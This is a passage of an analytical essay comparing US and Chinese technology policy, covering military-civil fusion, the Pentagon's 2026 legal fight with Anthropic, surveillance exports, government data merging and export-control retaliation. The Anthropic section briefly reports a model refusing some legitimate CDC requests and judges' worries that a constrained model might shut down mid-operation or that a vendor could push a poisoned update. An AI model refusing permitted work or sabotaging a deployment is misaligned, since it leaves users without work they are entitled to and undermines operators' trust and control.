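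American sanctions miss many of their intended targets. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the newer suppliers and research institutions in their data were not sanctioned. Sanctioning them all would be hard because many also do civilian business.

American officials who condemned China's military-civil fusion rarely mentioned that China had borrowed parts of it from the United States, and the Chinese government accused them of hypocrisy. The accusation was fair if the Americans objected to close ties between companies and the military, which the United States also had, but less so if they objected that Chinese companies could not refuse to work with the military.

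### The American programmes

In 2015 the Pentagon opened a Silicon Valley office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to buy from companies that would not put up with ordinary military procurement, which can take years. The office advertises a problem, asks for short proposals and pays for a prototype. A successful prototype can lead directly to a larger contract.

In 2018 Google showed that an American company could withdraw from a military project. After thousands of its employees signed a petition against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, the company announced that it would not renew the contract. General Joseph Dunford, the country's top military officer, later complained that Google's activities in China were helping the Chinese army, but the government did not cut the company off, and Google went on pursuing other Pentagon work.

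Ties between American technology companies and the military became much closer in 2025. In June the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, to advise it on adopting technology. They joined a new unit called Detachment 201. They were the technology chiefs of Meta and of the data company Palantir, the product chief of OpenAI, and an adviser to the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab who had run research at OpenAI. If the PLA gave ranks to executives at Tencent and DeepSeek, American officials would almost certainly cite it as proof of military-civil fusion.

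That summer the Pentagon also signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The combined ceiling of $800 million is well above the total value of the priced Chinese awards that McFaul and colleagues found, though the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the Chinese total leaves out secret work. In November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data with the work of universities and companies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, the mission's purposes include national security and winning the AI race. A foreign observer would struggle to tell whether the programme is civilian or military, and American officials have long made the same complaint about China.

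### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. It loosened its usual terms for them, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but kept bans on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These bans were only contractual. The company could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it, according to Judge Rita Lin's history of the dispute in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

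In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

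Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated matters. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had just described Anthropic in a memorandum as an unacceptable threat. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

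Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it, and the courts disagreed. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but left the Pentagon free to end its own contracts.

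On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and considered Hegseth's decision reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

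The judges differed partly over what the risk was. Michael first said that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the military had them, and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. Lin thought these changing reasons looked like a pretext. But a model can also fail a user without interference, because its training makes it refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude declined some of its requests. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. At a hearing in May, Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This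 is a real concern, but the government conceded before Lin that it applies to every supplier of such models, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic received the label.

The Pentagon says it must be able to use Claude for every lawful purpose and that a supplier can't veto operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the case more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become essential to military work and then reserve control over lawful uses of its product.

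Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates basic rights. It denies wanting a say in military decisions, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

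### Whether a company can refuse

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the cooperation? | Party leaders set the aim, and local governments, funds and tenders draw companies in | The Pentagon and companies seek each other out, but since January 2026 the Pentagon has set one rule for AI contracts |
| Can a company refuse? | Usually, by not bidding; refusing a direct order would be much harder | Yes, as Google did in 2018 |
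| What happens if it does? | It forgoes contracts and subsidies; vague laws allow worse | Nothing much to Google; Anthropic faced exclusion and an attempted boycott |
| Who can review the decision? | Party and state bodies, with no independent court | Federal courts, which reached opposite results in 2026 |

Chinese companies have more room to resist than Pence and Pompeo implied. When regulators demanded user data from the taxi-hailing company Didi, it delayed and then handed over printouts, which were much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. These requests were civilian, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to the PLA. Kania thought that no Chinese company could refuse the military as openly as an American one, and nothing since then suggests otherwise. The safest course for a Chinese company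 is to avoid dealing with the military, and most do.

An American company can publicly refuse the military and then sue. The penalty for doing so changed in 2026, mainly through the attempted boycott. Any customer can stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but forbidding thousands of other companies to deal with that supplier is a different kind of power. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. Retired senior officers, technology trade associations, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that others now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

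### Is the United States building its own fusion policy?

If military-civil fusion means that the armed forces use civilian technology through close ties with companies, the United States had it long before China did. The American programmes of 2025 extend a tradition that Chinese planners were trying to reproduce. The claim that the United States has adopted fusion is more interesting if fusion means what Washington said it meant, a system in which companies can't refuse to help the military.

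In that sense the events of 2026 brought American practice closer to the Chinese practice it had condemned. Hegseth threatened to compel a company to supply the army on his terms, which is roughly what Pompeo had accused Beijing of doing. He did not need a Chinese example, since the Defense Production Act dates from 1950. When Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, they complained that a company was dictating to the military and did not mention China. Competition with China partly explains the hurry to adopt AI, but there is little evidence that anyone in Washington took China's policy as a model.

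Rivalry with Russia and China did lead to one of the laws, though. Congress passed the law behind the September ruling in 2018, when it was worried about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment in government networks. The older law that Hegseth used dates from 2010 and arose from a similar concern. In its own instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth used both laws against an American company. American interrogators had likewise taken their methods from training in how to resist Chinese interrogators.

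Those who argue that contracts and courts make the American system different are right that American companies can get government decisions reviewed. Anthropic got the government's internal memoranda into evidence, won an order against the president's ban, and kept criticising the Pentagon throughout. No Chinese company could expect any of this. It is less clear how much review protects a company in practice. In April, when the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military supply during a war. If the full court leaves the September ruling in place, an American company will still be able to refuse the Pentagon and sue it, but the Pentagon will be able to exclude the company from military work as a security risk, with little need to show that the company meant any harm.

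## Surveillance at home and surveillance technology sold abroad

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for two purposes, one of which was mass surveillance of Americans. American officials usually describe mass surveillance as something China practises at home, with technology it also sells abroad. In May 2019 Adam Schiff, then chair of the House intelligence committee, warned that Chinese exports helped other countries "emulate Beijing's model of social and political control". That October the American government restricted trade with Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese camera makers, over their part in the repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. American companies had supplied much of the technology used in that repression. The American government has since begun to connect its own databases.

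### What a safe city contains

A safe city is a set of police technologies that a government buys as one system. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) describes its core as software that gathers data from criminal records, other government databases and networked cameras, some of which recognise faces or number plates. If a camera reads the plate of a stolen car, the software finds the number in the police database and shows the car on a map, and an operator in a command centre sends the nearest patrol. The police could follow a journalist's car in the same way by adding its number to the database.

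The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, the largest supplier, said in 2018 that its safe city systems served more than 700 cities in over 100 countries. Three Western research groups counted between 18 and 52 countries with Chinese surveillance technology in 2018 and 2019. Greitens counted only complete platforms, not purchases of cameras alone, and still found 80 countries that had adopted one since 2008. She thought the true figure lay between the Western counts and Huawei's, because Huawei had a reason to exaggerate.

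A deal with the Philippines in November 2018 was fairly typical. During a visit by Xi Jinping, the interior department agreed that Huawei and a Chinese construction company would install 12,000 cameras and a command centre linking the police, fire and prison services. The two sides aimed to cut crime by 15 percent and improve response times by 25 percent. The Export-Import Bank of China, a state lender, was to provide 19.11 billion pesos of the 20.31 billion cost, or 94 percent. IBM already had smart city projects in several Philippine cities.

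### Who buys surveillance AI

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has counted the governments that use AI to watch the public. His first index, in 2019, listed 75 of 176 countries, and the update, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (2022), lists 97 of 179. The most common tool in the update was facial recognition in public places, used in 78 countries, and the least common was social media monitoring, used in 38. Feldstein worked from public sources, so better reporting may explain some of the increase, and he counted both lawful and abusive uses. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022), he classed 52 of the 97 countries as democracies.

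In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) traced who sells to whom. They started from the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's first index, then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies named there and of others from a financial database. Software extracted the seller's country, the buyer's country and the year of each deal, and research assistants checked the results. The economists found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly involving facial recognition. Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215, so companies from other countries made more than 70 percent.

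Rich democracies buy more technology of every kind, so raw totals are misleading. Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI than their other purchases would predict, and more likely to get it from China. American exports did not lean towards either kind of government. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

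| Importing countries | All sellers | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

On average, weak democracies and autocracies made only slightly more deals with Chinese sellers than strong democracies did, which is consistent with Greitens's earlier finding of little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of Chinese platforms. But the weak democracies and autocracies bought much less from other sellers, so China had 26 percent of their deals and only 9 percent of the strong democracies'.

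In her own data, Greitens found that high crime and strategic importance to Beijing both made a purchase more likely. Her newer work, *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (2025), gives more weight to politics. She reports that the strongest predictor of who received Chinese surveillance technology was a formal "strategic partnership" with China. She distinguishes authoritarian leaders who want help staying in power from other governments that want less violent crime and find that China offers help quickly and cheaply. Some governments, including those of Vietnam, Hungary and the United Arab Emirates, take security assistance from both China and the United States.

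China offers other countries police and security cooperation as well as technology. In June 2026 the University of Texas's Strauss Center, which published *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), reported at least 205 Chinese police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006.

Beraja and colleagues also matched the deals against a database of political unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Their imports had not been rising beforehand, which suggests the unrest prompted the purchases. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. The imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but they need not have caused it. A government cracking down on protests may buy cameras and weaken its courts at the same time.

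In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) tested the effects more directly by following countries that received Huawei technology. They found that digital repression increased in the autocracies, but they found no effect in the democracies, which they said were more likely to have privacy laws and institutions to enforce them. The benefits for public safety are also uncertain. Feldstein reports that Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and that crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years.

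### American and allied sellers

China got much of its surveillance technology from American companies. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, traces 25 years of sales using leaked documents and more than 100 interviews. American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies. German, Japanese and South Korean companies also sold some, but far less.

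Beijing began planning the Golden Shield, a programme to computerise its police, soon after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and American companies supplied parts of it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they also sold software to the American government that was meant to prevent crime and terrorism by finding links in large collections of data. They soon offered the same thing to China. A former police official from Xinjiang told Kang, "These concepts all came from the West."

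The clearest case of copying involves i2, a program for analysing police data that IBM bought in 2011. IBM licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell it in China. Landasoft later released a rival product, and one of its project managers wrote in a leaked email that "the platform is developed based on i2". Xinjiang's police used the Landasoft software to run a system that combined data on most of the population and gave people labels such as "went on pilgrimage". In one week of 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of any sale of i2 to the Xinjiang police.

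This case meets the first three tests for copying, since the American product came first, Landasoft had sold it for years, and the leaked records show that Landasoft reused i2's system for displaying data. But the borrower was a company, and the policy was China's own. Officials in Xinjiang decided to combine their databases after deadly riots in 2009, and Xi demanded a crackdown after a bombing in 2014. Without i2, the police would still have wanted such a system, but it would probably have been cruder or arrived later.

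American sales of surveillance technology to China fell considerably from 2019, after the sanctions over Xinjiang. By then Chinese companies could replace much of the foreign equipment, and China was selling surveillance technology to countries such as Iran and Russia. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, 2026) analyses leaked files from one exporter, Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system.

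American companies told Kang that they had obeyed export laws, and they may well have, since the 1989 American ban on selling police equipment to China does not cover general-purpose products such as databases and servers. Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows* describes a proposal to require licences for cloud services and AI models when the customer is a high-risk security agency.

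American allies also sell surveillance tools, and their customers often deliberately mix suppliers. In Saudi Arabia, according to Feldstein, Huawei won contracts for "safe city" projects, the British arms maker BAE supplied systems for intercepting internet traffic, and Japan's NEC provided facial recognition cameras. Google and Microsoft ran cloud servers there.

The best-known surveillance product from a US ally is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that takes over a phone and copies its messages. The FBI bought a licence to test it in 2019. The Biden administration put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, and in March 2023 Biden barred federal agencies from using spyware that endangered national security or that foreign governments had used against dissidents. But in September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants,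 signed a $2 million contract with another Israeli-founded spyware company, Paragon. The Biden White House put the contract on hold, and the Trump administration let it go ahead in August 2025.

### Why competing sellers offer the same package

In this invented example, competition for buyers makes two packages alike. A city scores each bid out of ten on price and credit, on completeness, and on speed of delivery.

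| Bid | Price and credit | Completeness | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese safe city with a state loan | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 |
| American software alone | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| American full package with a government loan and quick export licence | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 |

The American seller raises its score from 15 to 25 points by adding what the Chinese seller already offers. It doesn't have to study the Chinese bid, because it can see what to add from the city's scoring rules.

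The scoring also discourages restrictions on use. If the American company wants a clause that forbids using the system to track protesters, the clause earns no points, and a police chief may see it as a drawback. A company one point behind has good reason to drop it. Competing packages therefore tend to become alike in the features customers will pay for, and they rarely include restrictions on use unless the law in the seller's country requires them.

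Pakistan bought an $18.5 million internet monitoring system from Sandvine, a Canadian company, according to Feldstein. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Sandvine had withdrawn from Pakistan in 2023 and that the authorities had replaced its equipment with technology from Geedge. The new system also used components from American and French suppliers.

Western analysts draw different lessons from cases like this. The Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* recommends that Australia work with the United States and India on alternatives for countries that might otherwise buy from China. The Vanderbilt paper on Geedge recommends stricter American export controls. Pakistan's experience suggests that one seller's withdrawal does little to stop a determined buyer, though controls on components might still slow it down. Any alternatives the allies offer will be scored the same way as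 everyone else's.

Buyers can also push sellers towards better safeguards. When Philippine legislators asked whether the Huawei deal complied with the country's cybersecurity rules, the interior secretary replied that Filipinos would manage all the data. In Malta, after citizens objected to facial recognition, the director of a Huawei project promised that the company would not operate the equipment and that the data would stay in the country. Neither promise shows what Huawei's equipment does, but an American company bidding in Malta would have had to make much the same promises.

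### The Digital Silk Road and the American export programme

China's government has organised its technology exports since about 2015 under the name Digital Silk Road. This is the technology side of the Belt and Road Initiative, through which Chinese banks and companies build infrastructure abroad. It is more a label for many separate deals, often with state credit, than a single programme. *China's AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*, from USAGM, the American government's overseas broadcasting agency, describes poorer countries paying for surveillance systems with natural resources, and Chinese companies training local security staff.

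On 23 July 2025, the day his AI strategy was released, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Companies form a consortium to offer a "full stack", which includes chips, data centres, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

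By the end of June 2026 the department had 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that this was three times what officials had expected and that one of them called the contest "a race America has to win". The department renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in the programme's title, then picked the first 33 consortia in November. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The consortia get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. From 30 November companies could also apply for help with single deals, without offering the full stack.

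| | Digital Silk Road | American export programme |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Sales, influence and partnerships | Sales, and less dependence on rivals' AI |
| Who pays | The buyer, often with a Chinese state loan | The buyer, sometimes with federal financing |
| Rules on suppliers | State loans generally go to projects with Chinese contractors | No Chinese companies or technology |
| Rules on use | Few public ones; Beijing promises not to interfere in buyers' affairs | Export controls and rules on who may receive the technology |

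The American programme has more formal conditions, but they mostly concern who gets the technology. The original order, as the Federal Register summarises it, requires applicants to name target countries, explain who will own and run the data centres, and comply with export controls, investment rules and end-user policies. Such rules can keep advanced chips away from China. None of the order's five requirements limits what a buyer's police may do to its citizens, although officials can consider human rights when deciding on export licences. In April William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of trade promotion, told American companies that the programme would help build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values", but the values are not a separate condition for buyers.

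China began such exports first, and American officials plainly had them in mind, since the order aims to reduce the world's dependence on adversaries' AI. The programme is therefore a response to a rival, but it is harder to call it a copy. Foreign governments want bundled products, state loans and diplomatic help from any seller, and the United States used these long before China did. The American Export-Import Bank was founded in 1934, and China's in 1994.

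China's example probably explains why Washington now promotes whole AI systems so urgently. Its AI exports programme may change little, however. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could become a way of approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

### Merging government data at home

Aaronson and Moreno argue in *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* that the Trump administration is copying parts of China's data policy. In 2014 Beijing announced a social credit system, under which government agencies could share data on citizens and companies, and officials would use it to rate creditworthiness and encourage approved moral values. In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another to "eliminate information silos" and fight fraud and waste. *The New York Times* reported that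 the White House had chosen the data company Palantir to help combine the records. Palantir says the reporting is wrong.

Aaronson and Moreno warn that a single dataset is easier to hack than many separate ones, and that officials could use it to profile Americans or target groups they dislike. They add that people who expect such misuse may lie to the government, which would make its statistics worse. The administration acknowledged part of the danger in April 2025, when it restricted foreign adversaries' access to bulk data on Americans, including health and location data.

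These are good reasons to worry about the merger, but they don't show that the idea came from China. It existed in the United States before the Chinese plan. Researchers proposed a federal data centre in 1965, and the alarm this caused helped lead to the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how agencies share personal records. After the attacks of 2001, the Pentagon began the Total Information Awareness project to search for terrorists in combined public and private data, and Congress stopped funding it in 2003.

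Aaronson and Moreno also cite no official who studied the Chinese system, and the two programmes share few incidental details. Trump's order includes no ratings or moral values. China's system, despite its reputation, has no single national score covering every citizen. It works mostly through blacklists, such as the courts' list of people who ignore judgments, and through ratings of companies. Its designers wanted to make people and businesses more trustworthy, whereas the stated aim of Trump's order is efficiency.

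Governments with no Chinese rival to imitate have also merged data. Denmark and Estonia use a personal number to link their population, tax and health registers, and the law limits who may see which records. The fourth test therefore counts against copying, because ministries everywhere find combined records useful. China may still have made the idea easier to accept, for example through the argument that AI needs large datasets, but Aaronson and Moreno offer no direct evidence of that.

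### AI in immigration enforcement

American immigration enforcement is the closest US parallel to Chinese police systems. The journalist Megan Stack, whose essay appears in China Heritage's *Surveillance States*, returned from China in 2025 feeling that she had seen America's future. She reports that ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract that April for software to track people leaving the country and help decide whom to deport first. *Wired* reported the same month that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, a team set up to cut spending, had begun combining immigration records with Social Security and tax data. Immigration officers have since used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with photographs in government databases.

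The Xinjiang system and the ICE software both combine records from many sources and help officers choose whom to pursue. Xinjiang's system covered nearly everyone in a native population, and people could lose points for growing a beard, while ICE mainly targets people it believes are in the country unlawfully. The difference is smaller for foreign students. The State Department planned to search their social media posts with AI, and the government moved against some who were in the country legally and had joined lawful pro-Palestinian demonstrations.

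ICE had used Palantir's software since 2014, before Xinjiang's police bought Landasoft's, so it did not need China for any of this. Both products belong to an American line of programs that search for connections between people, phones and places. In 2010 the makers of i2 sued Palantir, accusing it of obtaining their software by fraud, and the companies settled the following year. In Galton's terms, the two governments' tools look alike partly because they come from the same source. Stack's account has the history backwards in one respect, because China got predictive policing from American companies before she saw it there.

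### Who can still stop it

American judges have reviewed several of the data transfers, with mixed results. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let Musk's team use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington halted the tax agency's sharing of addresses with ICE, but by then the agency had handed over data on about 47,000 people. The Privacy Act offers weak protection because it allows disclosures for "routine" purposes, and agencies decide for themselves what counts as routine.

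Congress could close that gap, as it once ended Total Information Awareness, but it hasn't. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has asked experts how to update the Privacy Act. In response to the Associated Press investigation, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said Congress would eventually have to subpoena technology companies, according to Value the Markets' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role*.

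States and cities have done more. In May 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its agencies from getting round warrant requirements by buying personal data from brokers. Many cities have restricted facial recognition, though their police have sometimes asked a neighbouring force to run searches for them.

Chinese courts can restrain companies more easily than they can restrain the police. When a Hangzhou wildlife park required visitors to scan their faces, the law professor Guo Bing sued, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his data. Kang describes the Yang family, farmers in Jiangsu province who won a ruling in June 2015 that officials had seized their land illegally. Within weeks the police had identified hundreds of human rights lawyers with Golden Shield technology and detained them, and a court then overturned the ruling. The police have since put more than a dozen cameras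 around the Yangs' house.

Chinese journalists can rarely investigate the police, so much of the evidence about police surveillance comes from leaks to foreigners. Public anger has occasionally had an effect. In September 2020 the city of Suzhou launched a phone app that scored residents' civic behaviour, then withdrew it days later because people mocked it online. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou tried to stop bank customers from protesting about frozen deposits by turning the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which barred them from travelling. After an outcry the city punished five officials, but it kept the health code system until the national government dropped its Covid controls that December.

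## Export controls, state ownership and rules on what models may say

Washington restricted trade with Hikvision and Dahua in 2019 by adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that may receive American goods only under licence. China had no working equivalent at the time. It has since created its own lists and given its officials most of the same powers, while condemning Washington for using them.

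### Retaliation in kind

Retaliation in kind starts when one state uses a legal power that its rival lacks. The rival protests, writes a similar power into its own law and uses it in reply. Both governments then have something to bargain with, so they may negotiate and suspend their measures. They rarely repeal them, because a threat only helps in the next negotiation if officials can still carry it out.

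A state can easily copy a rival's export control law, but an export control hurts a rival only if the rival can't readily buy the goods elsewhere. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the machines that make them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors, missiles and hard drives. The United States and China can therefore use nearly identical clauses to restrict quite different goods.

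In an early exchange over TikTok, President Trump signed an executive order against the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, in August 2020. Three weeks later China's commerce ministry restricted exports of "personalized information push service technology", according to the law firm Clifford Chance's guide *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. This covers the kind of recommendation system that made TikTok successful, so ByteDance could no longer sell its system abroad without Beijing's approval. China had kept a catalogue of restricted technologies since 2001, so it only had to add an entry.

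### From chips to rare earths

The American chip rules of 7 October 2022 were much broader. According to Kot, the Commerce Department justified them by saying that the Chinese army used supercomputers to help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. An industry expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

The US Commerce Department also expanded its Entity List. It added Huawei in May 2019, and by October 2025 the list included 1,103 organisations in mainland China, according to Cui Fan, a Beijing trade professor who sits on advisory bodies of China's commerce ministry. *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, published by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates his account. The US department added at least 50 Chinese organisations between 12 September and 8 October 2025 alone.

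China built its own system over the same years. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and in October 2024 the government published rules that let the commerce ministry control some foreign products made with Chinese materials or technology. American rules of this kind had stopped Dutch and Japanese companies from selling chip-making machines to China, and Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* concludes that they inspired the Chinese rules. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, Beijing in principle stopped licensing exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optics and ammunition.

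In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). A foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "politicizing and weaponizing trade and tech issues", the same state newspaper reported in *AI is humanity’s common asset* (2025). In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but the same day it warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world.

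In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for some rare earths. The two governments met in London in June, and Washington agreed to remove some of its restrictions. According to Cui, American officials had until then always said that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation. If he is right, China's retaliation made the controls something the two sides could bargain over.

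On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on its restricted list. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a supplier and another owns 20 percent, the supplier falls under the same restrictions without appearing on the list. China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely malicious in nature" about an hour after its release, according to Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact*. Ten days later the ministry adopted its own ownership rule in a package on rare earths.

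| Clause | American version | Chinese version, 9 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies owned by listed ones | Half or more, from 29 September 2025 | Half or more |
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Usually 25 percent of value, since 1987 | 0.1 percent, for certain rare-earth magnets and related materials |
| Foreign goods made with controlled technology | Since 1959; aimed at Huawei from May 2020 | Certain rare earths |
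| Resale from one foreign country to another | May need a licence | Needs a licence for certain rare earths |

Under the content rule, a Japanese factory selling a $100 magnet to a Korean customer would need Beijing's permission if the magnet contained ten cents' worth of listed Chinese metals. The usual American threshold would be $25. The law firm Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), a note for companies, uses American names for the Chinese clauses. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls the ownership clause a "direct response" to the American one, though the Chinese clause probably covers only the items in the same notice. The ministry also promised case-by-case review of exports for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, a threshold close to the one in the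 American chip rules of 2022.

### Escalation or reply

American officials said the Chinese package came "out of the blue". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argued that because the rules named no country, China was taking on the whole world. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the rules an escalation and said an American equivalent would require a licence for every sale, anywhere, of a chip made with American technology.

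Cui answers that Americans were objecting to their own methods. He quotes the saying that "every accusation is a confession" and compares the size of the two countries' export control systems. China controlled about 900 items and the United States more than 3,000. China's list named 74 American organisations, while the American list named 1,103 Chinese ones.

Cui's counts show that the American system was much larger, but they don't rebut Doshi's point about how far a single rule extends. A short list can do a lot of damage when customers have few other suppliers. Cui's charge of hypocrisy is stronger, because Beijing condemned applying national export law to foreign companies and then did so itself.

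An American official told the *Financial Times* that China could not have written such complex rules in two weeks. Cui, a well-placed Chinese adviser, agrees. He traces the preparation to a Communist Party decision of October 2019 and says Chinese scholars had studied American long-arm laws since the 1990s. The American clauses came first, and Cui writes that China learned from the American system as it improved its own. The ownership clause and its timing look like a reply to September's rule, while the rest had been in preparation for years.

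China might have restricted rare earths without any American example, since it set export quotas on them until the World Trade Organization ruled against it in 2014. But those quotas covered only what left China, not what a Japanese factory sold to a Korean customer. The American model probably explains why China later sought to control such foreign sales.

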